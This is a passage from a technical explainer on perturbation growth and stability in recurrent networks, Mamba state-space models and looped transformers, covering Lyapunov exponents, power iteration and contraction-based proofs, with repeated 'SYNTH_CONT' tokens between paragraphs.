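A small perturbation grows 34-fold by step 10 and is below its original size by step 16. In the earlier two-by-two example, growth came from one coordinate feeding the other. A single unit has only one coordinate, so all the growth here comes from the states the unit passes through.

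The Lyapunov exponent of this run is −0.93, but the average growth rate over 100 steps is −0.78 because it includes the early growth. If the tester discards the first 20 steps, the average reaches −0.93 almost at once. Discarding an initial stretch is standard when estimating exponents, but here it leaves the 34-fold growth out of the estimate.

The exponent also doesn't apply to a perturbation large enough to push the unit across zero. If the unit starts at −0.01 instead of 0.01, it settles at −0.859 instead of 0.859. The two runs then stay 1.72 apart, 86 times their initial difference of 0.02.

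### The QR algorithm

With many units, multiplying the Jacobians together and taking the singular values of the product works only for short sequences, because repeated multiplication turns almost every direction towards the fastest-growing one and rounding erases information about the others. If the largest and smallest exponents differ by 1 per step, the smallest is lost after about 36 steps in double precision and about 16 in single precision.

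The standard algorithm avoids this by regularly restoring the directions to right angles. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, give a version for recurrent networks:

1. Run the model until its state has settled into its usual range.
2. Choose m directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and make them the columns of a matrix Q.
3. At each step, multiply Q by the Jacobian at the current state, then advance the state.
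4. Every few steps, use a QR decomposition to split the result into a new Q, whose columns are again at right angles, and an upper triangular matrix R with positive diagonal entries.
5. Add the logarithm of each diagonal entry of R to a running total for that column, and continue with the new Q.
6. Discard the totals from an initial stretch, in which the directions are still turning into place, and divide the rest by the number of steps they cover.

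The first diagonal entry of R is the factor by which the first direction stretched. The second is the factor for the second direction after removing the part that lies along the first, so the product of the two is the factor by which a small area grew. The average logarithms of the diagonal entries therefore give the exponents in order, starting with the largest.

The entries of R above the diagonal measure shear, and the algorithm discards them. In the two-by-two example, shear causes the temporary growth. The matrix A is already upper triangular, so if the starting directions are the two axes, R equals A at every step. Both estimates are then exactly ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105 from the first step, and they do not show the nearly fourfold peak.

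If the tester takes the same axes in reverse order, the estimates after 100 steps are −0.058 and −0.152, and both approach −0.105 slowly. Their sum is correct throughout, so checking it would not reveal the individual errors.

### Costs, checks and common mistakes

For a network with N densely connected units, multiplying Q by the Jacobian takes about N²m multiplications per step, and each QR decomposition takes on the order of Nm². Computing only the largest exponents keeps m small, so it takes much less computation. *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks* (2025) computes the top 10% of exponents in simulations of 2,000 units, and all of them only in simulations of 500 units.

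Computing a Lyapunov spectrum takes little time for small trained networks. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* reports that it took about 4% of the time needed to train the network. QR decomposition took the most time, so doing it less often sped up the calculation almost in proportion.

If the decompositions are too far apart, however, the directions become nearly parallel again. Engelken and colleagues recommend an interval proportional to the logarithm of the largest acceptable ratio between the singular values, divided by the spread of the exponents. With an acceptable ratio of a million and a spread of 1 per step, that is about 14 steps. Too long an interval flattens the spectrum, starting with the most negative exponents, but affects the largest exponent much less.

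The calculation is also sequential, since each step starts from the directions left by the last. *Generalized Orders of Magnitude for Scalable, Parallel, High-Dynamic-Range Computation* (Heinsen and Kozachkov, 2025) presents a method that processes many steps in parallel. It stores numbers as logarithms, so that long products don't overflow, and replaces directions that have become nearly collinear. The method estimated spectra orders of magnitude faster than sequential methods on systems from fields including climatology and biochemistry.

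To check their results, Engelken and colleagues varied the length of the run, the QR interval, the starting directions and the numerical precision. Two further checks take little compute. The largest exponent should match the growth rate of a small perturbation in a paired run with resets, and the sum of all the exponents should equal the average logarithm of the absolute value of the Jacobian's determinant.

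None of these checks will detect that part of the model's state has been left out of the calculation. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries two sets of numbers forward, a cell state that stores information and a hidden state that passes it on. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) therefore uses a Jacobian with four blocks, for the effect of each state on itself and on the other. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* computes exponents for the hidden states only. A perturbation stored in the cell state may barely affect the hidden state at first but affect it more later, so a test of the hidden state alone could miss it.

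A network can also have more exponents than the system it imitates. *Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states* (2026) notes that a reservoir computer, a large fixed recurrent network with a trained output, has one exponent per state variable. Checking that the network reproduces the real system's exponents is useful, but the extra exponents also affect how errors behave.

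### Finding the largest gain without the full Jacobian

The Tiny Recursive Models that solve Sudoku puzzles have a state of 99,328 numbers. Their Jacobian has nearly 10 billion entries and would take about 40 gigabytes in single precision. *Power iteration* finds the Jacobian's largest singular value, which is the largest gain in one step, without computing the whole matrix.

It needs two operations. A Jacobian-vector product, Jv, shows what a small perturbation in direction v becomes after one step. A vector-Jacobian product, Jᵀw, carries a vector backward through the same step, as training does with error gradients. Each typically costs a small multiple of running the step itself. The procedure is:

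1. Choose a random direction v of length 1.
2. Compute w = Jv. The length of w is the current estimate of the largest gain.
3. Compute Jᵀw, rescale it to length 1 and use it as the new v.
4. Repeat until the estimate stops changing.

Each round of power iteration multiplies v's component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's gain. In the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions and one direction of gain 30, one round typically raises the estimate from about 1.4 to about 29.98.

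Convergence is slower when the largest gains are close together. If the top two are 30 and 29, ten rounds only halve the share of the second direction relative to the first. The estimated gain is nearly right by then, but v may still be a mixture of the two directions. Injecting the perturbation therefore requires a stricter convergence test than estimating its gain.

The estimate is a lower bound on the largest gain, because every v is a direction one could perturb. Repeating the search from several random starts reduces the chance of missing a larger gain.

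For a true singular direction, applying Jᵀ to the rescaled output gives a vector whose length equals the gain. Krishna and colleagues used ten rounds and found that the length and the gain agreed within 1.3% across 1,100 estimates, of which 98.6% met their convergence criterion. The model's code blocked derivatives at certain points, which would have made the computed Jacobian incomplete, so they removed the blocks and confirmed that the model's outputs stayed the same.

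The same method can find the worst perturbation over k steps. The tester carries v forward through all k steps and back before rescaling it. Repeating this for several values of k gives the amplification envelope and its peak, although each run needs more time and memory as k grows.

### Random and trained networks

Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2023) computed the full spectrum of growth rates for networks with random connections. The spectrum kept the same shape from 200 to 10,000 units, so the number of directions in which perturbations grow increased in proportion to network size.

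They summarised each spectrum with two numbers. The *entropy rate*, the sum of the positive exponents, measures how fast the dynamics amplify uncertainty about the state. The *attractor dimension* is the number of exponents, added from the largest down, that brings the sum to zero, counting only a fraction of the last one. For exponents of 0.2, 0 and −0.5, it is 2.4, because 0.2 + 0 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0. In the continuous-time networks with tanh units, the dimension stayed below 10% of the number of units.

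When Engelken and colleagues strengthened the connections, the largest exponent kept rising, but the entropy rate eventually fell because more units were saturated and fewer directions expanded. A network with a higher largest exponent can therefore have a lower entropy rate. Random input that was the same for every starting state lowered both measures.

Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, has since derived the full spectrum of these networks analytically, in the limit of infinitely many units. The problem had been open for nearly four decades, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra produced the initial derivation. The result assumes that two limits can be interchanged. Clark also notes that some networks of spiking neurons are stable to infinitesimal perturbations but unstable to the removal of a single spike. A negative largest exponent would not reveal this instability.

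Engelken and colleagues also studied trained networks. One that had learned to produce a sine wave without input had a largest exponent of zero, because a shift in timing neither grew nor faded. For another task, they trained networks of 500 units with three methods. Full-FORCE, which trains all the recurrent connections to match the activity of a second network, produced the most negative largest exponent. But they caution that trained networks often have several stable patterns of activity, so a larger perturbation could still move a network from one to another.

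*On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* examined LSTMs trained to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or the next movement in motion-capture recordings. Networks tended to predict better when their largest exponent was closer to zero in the text task, and when their mean exponent was higher in the motion task. The spectrum of exponents neared its final shape after a few rounds of training, so it might help developers spot promising networks early.

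These correlations are with prediction quality, so they don't show that networks with more negative exponents are safer against harmful inputs. The estimates also came from 100-step runs that began with the hidden state at zero. As the one-unit example shows, early steps can shift an average over 100 steps. Averaging over ten input sequences reduces random variation, but it can't remove a bias that all ten share. The paper suggests a warm-up period to help the estimates converge faster.

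Averaging over time also hides when a network is most sensitive. In the 2023 thesis *Interpretation and Optimization of Recurrent Neural Network Performance Through Lyapunov Exponents Methodology*, Vogt found that input perturbations changed predictions most when the R values were largest. A tester can find these moments by keeping the individual values as well as their averages.

### Sudoku solvers that keep running

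Tiny Recursive Models normally stop after 16 steps. Krishna and colleagues ran them to step 512 on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles. The attention model and the MLP model each later solved more than two-thirds of the puzzles that were unsolved at step 16.

The model's state changed abruptly when it found a solution and then nearly stopped changing. Of the 875 puzzles that the attention model solved, it kept the solution to 859 from then on. It lost the other 16 solutions but had recovered them all by step 512.

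The researchers measured gains at 750 states per model, from 150 puzzles at five steps each. They compared the largest gain in any direction with the gain along the *direction of travel*, which points from the current state to the next one. For puzzles that the attention model solved between steps 17 and 512, the median gain along the direction of travel fell from 2.28 at step 16 to 0.31 at step 512. For puzzles it solved by step 16, the median fell from 0.83 to 0.25 over the same steps.

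The table compares these two models with a second attention model from a separate training run. The gains are medians at step 512, and the last two rows are for perturbations from solved states.

| | Attention model | Second attention model | MLP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved by step 16 / step 512 | 59.2% / 87.5% | 52.1% / 72.6% | 74.4% / 91.9% |
| Gain along direction of travel, solved | 0.25–0.31 | 0.20–0.21 | 0.47 |
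| Gain along direction of travel, unsolved | 2.09 | 2.16 | 2.82 |
| Largest gain, solved | about 27 | 18–19 | 6.4–6.7 |
| Largest gain, unsolved | 317 | 284 | 312 |
| Most expanding perturbation after 1 / 16 steps | 24.4 / 0.10 | 21.1 / 0.096 | 6.6 / 1.91 |
| Perturbation along direction of travel after 1 / 16 steps | 0.38 / 0.012 | 0.23 / 0.007 | 0.50 / 0.18 |

The second attention model behaves much like the first, and even the perturbation that shrinks least falls to about a tenth of its original size within 16 steps. In the MLP model, the median growth factor is 1.91 (95% interval for the median: 0.87 to 2.74), but results vary widely, and the perturbation shrinks in 42% of the states. The median is 0.91 for puzzles solved by step 16 and 3.10 for those solved later.

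One-step gains predict a perturbation's later size poorly, even along the direction of travel. In the first attention model, a perturbation in that direction shrinks to 0.38 of its original size after one step. At that rate, about 0.0000002 of it would remain after 16 steps, but the measured fraction is 0.012. The perturbation probably turns toward directions in which it shrinks more slowly, and rounding may also contribute.

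A single exponent can't describe how perturbations grow in these models, because growth depends on the state, the direction and the number of steps. At solved states of the first attention model, the largest growth rate of any perturbation is +3.2 over one step, but −0.14 per step over 16 steps. In the direction the state is moving, the 16-step rate is −0.28. At unsolved states, perturbations usually grow.

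An exponent computed over a very long run would mostly describe the period after a puzzle is solved. But the attention model normally stops at step 16, when about 41% of the puzzles are still unsolved and small perturbations are usually growing. A test for normal use should report solved and unsolved states separately and measure gains over the steps left before the model stops.

The gain doesn't show how far the state is moving, either. In a separate test, on mazes where the model's path matched the reference solution, the median gain along the direction of travel rose from 0.15 at step 2 to 0.61 at step 15. Over the same steps, the relative change in one part of the state fell from 0.44 to about 0.0000025. The state had almost stopped moving, even though each step removed a smaller share of a perturbation than before.

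The study also doesn't determine the worst-case growth over 16 steps. Krishna and colleagues followed the direction that grows most in one step, but another direction might grow less at first and last longer. One could search for such a direction with power iteration over all 16 steps. They also computed the derivatives in single precision, while the models normally run in a 16-bit format, where rounding has a larger effect.

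Measuring adversarial robustness would require derivatives with respect to the input. An attacker who can change only a puzzle's clues can't push the hidden state in every direction, so they may be unable to produce the largest gain computed for the state, even if that gain is correct.

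## How architecture and training set the duration of an effect

Inputs, sensor faults and rounding errors all change the same state in a recurrent model. If an input and an error change the state by the same vector, their later effects are identical, so a model that retains the input for 500 steps also retains the error for 500 steps. Architecture and training determine how long a change in each direction of the state lasts.

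### Why gradients vanish or explode

During training, the gradient shows how much an early state matters for a late output. Let L be the loss, the error that training reduces, at step T. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the state at an earlier step t is

∇L(t) = J(t)ᵀ J(t+1)ᵀ ··· J(T−1)ᵀ ∇L(T).

Backpropagation from step T to step t multiplies the gradient by the same Jacobians that carry a perturbation from t to T, transposed and in reverse order. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so the most a gradient can grow going backward equals the most a perturbation can grow going forward. In the two-by-two example from the first section, both limits peak at 3.91 over nine steps.

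If each step's Jacobian multiplies the length of any vector by at most 0.9, less than 0.003% of the gradient survives 100 steps. The weight gradient sums contributions from every step, so it doesn't vanish as a whole, but recent steps dominate it and the model learns little from distant ones. If every step multiplies the gradient's length by 1.1, the gradient grows almost 14,000-fold over 100 steps, and one update can ruin the weights.

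Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in his 1991 thesis. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture*, credit Bengio, Simard and Frasconi with a systematic account in 1994. A common remedy is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length before the update. Clipping stabilises training but does not limit the Jacobians, so the trained model may still amplify perturbations.

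### The half-life of a linear memory

The simplest memory is a single number that keeps a fraction a of its value at each step, h(t+1) = a h(t) + x(t). After k steps, a fraction aᵏ of a perturbation remains, so its half-life is ln 2 / (−ln a) steps.

| Factor a | Half-life in steps | Steps until 1% remains | Deviation from a constant push | Typical deviation from random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
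| 0.9 | 6.6 | 44 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 458 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 | 1,000 | 22.4 |

The last two columns give the eventual deviation when a disturbance of size 1 arrives at every step. A single perturbation never exceeds its initial size, so the peak gain is 1 for every value of a. A longer memory raises the peak deviation only when disturbances recur.

When the decay factor *a* is close to 1, small changes in it greatly affect how long a perturbation lasts. The factors 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than 1%, but their half-lives differ tenfold. The 16-bit number format bfloat16 has no value between about 0.996 and 1, so a program that stored 0.999 in this format would round it to exactly 1, and the perturbation would never fade.

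### Weight scale and the onset of chaos

In a large network with random connections, how long an effect lasts depends mainly on the weight scale g. Each weight is a random number with mean zero and variance g²/N, where N is the number of units. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers showed in 1988 that activity in a very large network of this kind without input dies out if g is below 1 and becomes chaotic if g is above 1.

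The threshold is easiest to see in a discrete-time network at rest. The tanh function has slope 1 at zero, so the Jacobian there is the weight matrix. Its eigenvalues fill a disc of radius g, so a small perturbation eventually shrinks to about g times its previous size at each step. The perturbation's half-life is 6.6 steps at g = 0.9 and 69 steps at g = 0.99.

Peak gain follows a different rule from duration, because the largest singular value of a large random weight matrix with spectral radius g is about 2g. At g = 0.9, the largest possible growth is 1.8-fold after one step and, according to random-matrix theory, peaks at about 2.3-fold at step 4. A randomly chosen perturbation shrinks by about 10% a step, so a test with random directions would miss this growth.

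Above the threshold, a small perturbation grows until it reaches a ceiling. *Discrete signaling mediates chaotic regularization in recurrent neural networks* (2026) estimates the growth rate for networks with continuous activity. The estimate is proportional to g² and to the slope of the activation function at the units' working points, and it stays finite as the network gets larger.

*Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks whose largest Lyapunov exponent is close to zero as at the "edge of chaos". Models often perform well there. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) found exponents near zero in its most accurate self-attention models. Models with symmetric weights, which are stable by design, had negative exponents and lower accuracy, though the symmetry constraint may have reduced accuracy for reasons other than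 stability.

### Gates and unitary weights

An LSTM updates its cell state c by the rule

c(t) = f(t) c(t−1) + i(t) z(t).

Here z(t) is new content. The forget gate f(t) and the input gate i(t) are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and its own previous output. If the gates didn't react to the perturbation, a deviation in the cell would shrink by the factor f(t) at each step. A forget gate held at 0.99 gives a half-life of 69 steps, while a gate near 0 erases both the memory and the perturbation. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly but has a single state, which it moves part of the way towards a new value at each step.

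Gates let a network vary how long an effect lasts from step to step, but they don't keep the peak gain at 1, because they depend on the state. Consider a one-unit LSTM that writes no new content, outputs tanh(c) and feeds this output to its forget gate with a weight of 4. Suppose c = 1 and the gate is at 0.9. A small increase in c also opens the gate further, which raises the derivative of the step from 0.9 to 1.05. The deviation therefore grows by 5%, even though the gate retains only 90% of the cell.

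Unitary weight matrices preserve the length of every vector. In a linear network with such weights, every perturbation therefore keeps its size, so the peak gain is 1 and the half-life is infinite. Because perturbations don't fade, independent noise added at every step accumulates, and the typical deviation after 10,000 steps is 100 times that of one step. With tanh units, perturbations shrink wherever the slope is below 1.

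Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, describe earlier work in which a strict constraint of this type reduced performance on several tasks. That work instead allowed the singular values to range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Even with ε = 0.01, the gain after 1,000 steps could be anywhere between 0.00004 and about 21,000.

### Stable recurrent models

Miller and Hardt call a model stable if each step brings any two states closer together by a fixed factor, under every input:

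‖F(h, x) − F(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ ‖h − h′‖, with λ < 1.

If each step contracts the ordinary distance between states by a factor of at most λ < 1, a perturbation never grows, and its gain after k steps is at most λᵏ. A plain tanh network contracts in this way if the largest singular value of its weight matrix is below 1.

They prove that such a model barely needs its recurrence. Old inputs fade, so a copy that starts from zero and reads only the last k inputs ends up within ε of the full model's state if

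k ≥ ln(LB / ((1−λ)ε)) / ln(1/λ),

where L is the model's sensitivity to its input and B is the largest input size. With LB = 1 and ε = 0.01, the copy needs 66 inputs at λ = 0.9 and 917 at λ = 0.99. They also show that gradient descent leads to nearly the same weights in the full and shortened models, provided that the learning rate falls quickly enough during training.

Miller and Hardt tested whether constraining networks to be stable hurts their performance. They first tuned unconstrained networks on four tasks, then retrained the best ones with the same hyperparameters, forcing the weights back into the stable region after every update.

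| Task and measure | Plain network | Stable plain network | LSTM | Stable LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in travel queries, F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words, perplexity (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters, bits per character (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

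Making the plain recurrent networks stable barely hurts their performance. Miller and Hardt describe the drop in the LSTM's performance on text as small, but its perplexity rises by 18%. In character-level modeling, the stable LSTM performs no better than the stable plain network.

Part of this disadvantage may come from the condition used to guarantee stability, which is stricter than necessary. Let f be the largest value the forget gate can take. In each row of the matrix that feeds the LSTM's output back to this gate, the absolute values of the weights must add up to less than (1−f)². At f = 0.99, this limit is 0.0001, so an LSTM with a long memory can hardly use its own output to control its forget gate.

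Miller and Hardt argue that even the unconstrained LSTMs are stable on real data. They searched for pairs of states that stay as far apart as possible while the network processes text from the dataset. The pairs moved closer together over about 80 steps in the character model and about 100 in the word model. Gradients also vanished in the unconstrained models, which performed nearly as well when limited to a moderately long context.

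This is much weaker evidence than a proof of contraction. A deviation may grow for dozens of steps before it shrinks, and the search could have missed the worst pair of states. The result also doesn't cover inputs that differ from the data, including any an attacker might choose.

### Stability on tasks with long memory

Miller and Hardt compared stable and unstable models on four tasks, none of which was designed to test long memory. They acknowledge that when the two kinds of model do equally well, either the task doesn't need long memory or the unstable model doesn't have it. Their experiments therefore can't show that stable models would match unstable ones on a task that needs long memory.

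A contracting model can have long memory, but only if λ is very close to 1 and the errors are small. As a rough calculation, suppose the model has to distinguish two stored values after 1,000 steps. The two states start at distance 1, and each step can add an error of size up to η. With a contraction factor of λ = 0.999 per step, up to 0.37 of that distance remains, and the errors can shift each state by up to 632η, so the values stay distinguishable if η is below about 0.0003. At λ = 0.99, the errors add up to at most 100η, but only 0.00004 of the distance remains, so η has to be below about 0.0000002.

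A model that doesn't contract everywhere can avoid this conflict if it has to store only a few distinct values. The one-unit network tanh(1.5h) from the previous section can store one bit by settling at its positive or negative resting point. Without further input, the bit lasts indefinitely, even though small perturbations near either point fade quickly. Miller and Hardt's definition excludes this network because states on opposite sides of zero never converge.

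Such a memory is hard to learn because the gradient vanishes along with the small perturbations, a dilemma that Bengio, Simard and Frasconi described in 1994. A perturbation large enough to push the state across zero flips the bit permanently. A test that uses only small perturbations would miss this failure.

### What the Mamba theorem covers

State-space models set the duration of an effect most directly. In Mamba, a family of state-space language models, each coordinate of the state is multiplied at each step by a decay factor exp(Δ(t)A), where A is a learned negative number and Δ(t) is a step size computed from the current input. With A = −1, a step size of 0.01 gives a half-life of 69 steps, and a step size of 0.001 gives 693. An input can therefore prolong or erase a memory by changing Δ(t), much as it can through a forget gate.

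Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, prove that the largest Lyapunov exponent of a Mamba layer can't be positive. The proof has four steps:

1. A is never positive, because the model computes it as the negative of an exponential.
2. Δ(t) is never negative, because it comes from a function with no negative outputs.
3. The matrices are diagonal, so the product of the Jacobians over many steps is the exponential of A times the sum of the step sizes. None of its entries can exceed 1.
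4. The logarithm of the largest entry, divided by the number of steps, is therefore at most zero, and so is its limit.

The same argument shows that a perturbation of the layer's state doesn't grow at any step if the inputs stay the same, so the peak gain is at most 1. This doesn't limit how long the perturbation lasts, because the exponent can still be zero. A restatement in the paper's appendix describes the deviations as "exponentially decreasing", but the proof shows only that they don't grow exponentially.

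The theorem as stated also covers small changes to the input, but the proof uses only the derivative with respect to the state. In Mamba, an input affects the decay factor and what the layer writes to and reads from its state. Suppose a coordinate holds the value 100 and a changed input lowers its decay factor from 0.99 to 0.5. The deviation is 49 after one step. It can't grow afterwards if later inputs are unchanged, but the proof doesn't limit its initial size.

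A full model also stacks many layers. If two layers each keep 90% of their state at every step, and the upper layer also adds the lower layer's previous state to its own, they form the two-by-two example from the first section. Each layer satisfies the theorem, but the pair amplifies a perturbation of the lower layer nearly fourfold.

The proof doesn't cover perturbations during text generation either. If a changed state makes the model choose a different token, that token becomes an input, so the two runs no longer receive the same inputs. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that two generated texts stay similar. Halloran and colleagues leave adversarial robustness to future work.

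### Mamba in mixed precision

Halloran and colleagues also tested whether Mamba tolerates 16-bit arithmetic, because the official software advised 32-bit precision. They compared each model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, at 32-bit and 16-bit precision. The table gives the average absolute difference in percentage points. FP16 and BF16 (bfloat16) are 16-bit formats, and Pythia and OpenELM are families of transformers.

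| | Mamba | Pythia | OpenELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models, FP16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | – |
| Pretrained models, BF16 | 0.48 | 0.41 | – |
| After fine-tuning, FP16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| After fine-tuning, BF16 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Before fine-tuning, Mamba was about as sensitive to lower precision as Pythia. One Mamba model and two Pythia models changed by more than a percentage point in BF16. After fine-tuning, Mamba had the smallest average differences, and none of its models changed that much. The 16-bit models were fine-tuned with small trainable add-ons called LoRA adapters, while the 32-bit models had all their weights updated, so precision wasn't the only difference.

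These results make 16-bit fine-tuning look practical, but they are a weak test of the theorem. Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, because new errors and new correct answers cancel out. Models this small also tend to score close to chance on MMLU. MMLU measures how a model rates given answers, so small errors never feed back through generated text. Pythia's pretrained models did about as well, even though they are transformers and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

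### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token. Here a step is one pass through the block, and perturbations can grow from pass to pass. Fu and colleagues trained six-layer models with 6, 9 and 12 loops and monitored the first 2,000 updates. In the 12-loop model, the loss stayed high and the state kept growing, even though every layer included normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size.

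Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trace this growth to the part of the update that carries the old state forward. They write the loop as

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + R(h(t), e),

where e is the input, which stays the same in every loop, and R contains the attention and other nonlinear layers. Earlier designs either passed on the whole state or let training choose A freely. In runs that diverged, A had learned a spectral radius (largest absolute eigenvalue) of 1 or more, while it stayed below 1 in runs that converged. Parcae makes A diagonal and keeps its entries between 0 and 1 with the same kind of exponential as Mamba.

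The constraint made training much less sensitive to the learning rate. Of five rates tested, the unconstrained model converged only at the lowest, a version with extra normalisation converged at the lowest two, and Parcae converged at all five. In a separate test on a 140-million-parameter model, training diverged without the constraint. Adding the constraint alone produced a model that was usable with eight loops but had a very high loss with one.

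Controlling A doesn't control R. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) proves for a small variant of Parcae that the constraint keeps the state bounded and guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that the loop reaches it. One or two of every ten randomly initialised models didn't settle within 20,000 loops. When all coordinates had the same decay factor, every fixed point that a loop reached was stable in the long run, but some perturbations grew in the first step.

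A single slow coordinate can determine how long the whole loop takes to settle. In one 32-coordinate model, raising one decay factor from 0.5 to 0.99 increased the settling time from 168 loops to 1,535. Over a few loops, the layers' normalisation can matter more than the decay factors. Normalisation divides by the spread of the values, so it is very sensitive to small changes when the spread is small. In an extreme test that shrank both the state and the input, Buehlmaier found perturbations that grew up to 147-fold over eight loops before fading.

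A stable fixed point doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Buehlmaier trained a model to copy a symbol across several positions in exactly eight loops. It was always correct after eight loops, 42% correct after ten and at chance from twelve onwards. Training had made the fixed point more stable, but the model produced its answer before its state reached that point. Models trained without direct carry (A = 0) usually learned this task too, so the memory could pass through the nonlinear layers. When the number of loops varied during training, a decay factor of 0.5 worked but factors of 0.02 and 0 failed. These training experiments used at most 32 coordinates per token, so larger models may behave differently.

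Other designs limit how the previous loop's output enters the next loop. Fu and colleagues use that output only to set how attention averages the current values, so its size doesn't directly determine the size of the result. Their models trained stably with up to 12 loops. *ARLoop* (2026) describes designs that normalise the state after every sublayer, rescale the part that carries the old state forward, or start with smaller weights. Feeding the original input in again at every loop also helps, but *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that some 16-layer models that did this oscillated instead of settling.

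Researchers disagree on whether looped models should settle to a fixed point. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) argues that fixed points reduce the resources needed for training and use, because the final state can stand in for the whole path. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) explains the saving in training. The gradient at a fixed point is an infinite sum over powers of the Jacobian, and contraction makes the later terms small enough to drop. If each pass through the loop halves deviations, the terms after the fifth contribute at most about 3% of the bound on the total. If each pass shrinks them by only 1%, that share is 95%. The saving is therefore largest when deviations fade quickly.

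### Penalising growth during training

Training can also discourage growth without strictly limiting it. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty on the Jacobian's spectral radius. To save computation, it estimates the radius with one step of power iteration, without first finding the fixed point. One step from a random direction can badly underestimate the strongest growth. Even an exact penalty on the spectral radius would allow temporary growth. For example, the two-by-two example has a spectral radius of 0.9, but its worst-case perturbation grows 3.91-fold.

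Adding noise to the hidden states during training penalises the growth of perturbations over several steps. In *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) show that weak noise has nearly the same average effect as adding a penalty to the loss. The main part of this penalty depends on how strongly the Jacobian products carry noise from each step to the final state, and on how sharply the loss curves in the resulting directions. Temporary growth therefore adds to the penalty only to the extent that it reaches the final state and affects the loss there.

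Lim and colleagues add noise only during training. They report that their classifiers withstood altered inputs better than other recurrent models and performed equally well on clean data. The penalty is an average over random noise, so a rare direction with a large gain may contribute little to it. Such training can improve robustness to typical perturbations, but it doesn't rule out a harmful one that an attacker could find by searching.

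Some networks should let perturbations grow, such as those that have to imitate a chaotic system. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) penalises the difference between the model's Jacobian and the real system's, so that perturbations grow in the model where they grow in the real system.

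## Proving a bound for every input

Testing can find perturbations that grow, but even a thorough search gives only a lower limit on the worst-case growth, because it may miss a perturbation that grows more. A proof gives an upper limit that covers every state and input in a stated set.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, show how much random sampling can underestimate a network's strongest reaction to a change in its input. They drew 10 million random pairs of input sequences for small recurrent networks and recorded the strongest reaction, then used gradients to search for a stronger one. On average, the gradient search found a stronger reaction than sampling did at every sequence length. The gap grew with sequence length because random draws become less likely to hit the worst case.

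*On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (Bonassi, Farina and colleagues, 2021) describes a statistical guarantee that is stronger than a test but weaker than a proof. The tester runs simulations with randomly drawn starting states and input sequences, then finds the smallest region of a given shape that contains all the outputs. By the paper's formula, 2,964 runs are enough to be 99.9999% confident that a new random run has less than a 1% chance of leaving the region. The new run has to come from the same distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the input.

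A stability proof holds only for inputs that meet its assumptions. *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) derives stability conditions for a simplified gated network on the assumption that every input lies between −1 and 1. The proof would not cover a value of 5 sent by a faulty sensor.

### Contraction, echo states and incremental stability

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, call a model *contracting* if any two runs with the same inputs satisfy

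deviation(k) ≤ C ρᵏ × deviation(0), with ρ < 1,

for the same C and ρ whatever the inputs and starting states. C limits how far a deviation can grow before it fades, so it is an upper limit on the peak gain. ρ is the factor by which the limit shrinks at each step. Miller and Hardt's stable models are the special case C = 1, in which the deviation has to shrink from the first step.

The *echo state property* is weaker. *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity* (2025) defines it as requiring the deviation between two runs with the same bounded inputs to tend to zero, but at no particular rate. It therefore doesn't limit the peak gain or the persistence time. The name comes from echo state networks, a kind of reservoir computer with random weights.

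Both definitions compare runs with identical inputs. *Incremental input-to-state stability* also allows the inputs to differ. Bonassi and colleagues define it with general functions, and its most common form is

deviation(k) ≤ C ρᵏ × deviation(0) + G × (largest input difference so far).

The first term describes how the effect of the starting state fades. The second term doesn't fade, because two runs that keep receiving different inputs can stay in different states. G limits that lasting difference per unit of input difference. The version without "incremental" limits only the size of the state, so it rules out runaway values but doesn't guarantee that two runs stay close.

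A proof of contraction alone therefore doesn't establish robustness. *BoBDeLaN* (2026), which proposes a controller for robots, points out that contraction doesn't quantify sensitivity to different inputs. If a developer multiplies the input weights of a linear model by 1,000, C and ρ stay the same, but every sensor error moves the state 1,000 times as far.

### How small errors add up

Contraction does limit the damage from repeated errors if one knows how far each error can move the state. Suppose that C = 1 and that an input error moves the state by at most ε at each step. The deviation left over from earlier steps shrinks by the factor ρ, and the new error adds at most ε:

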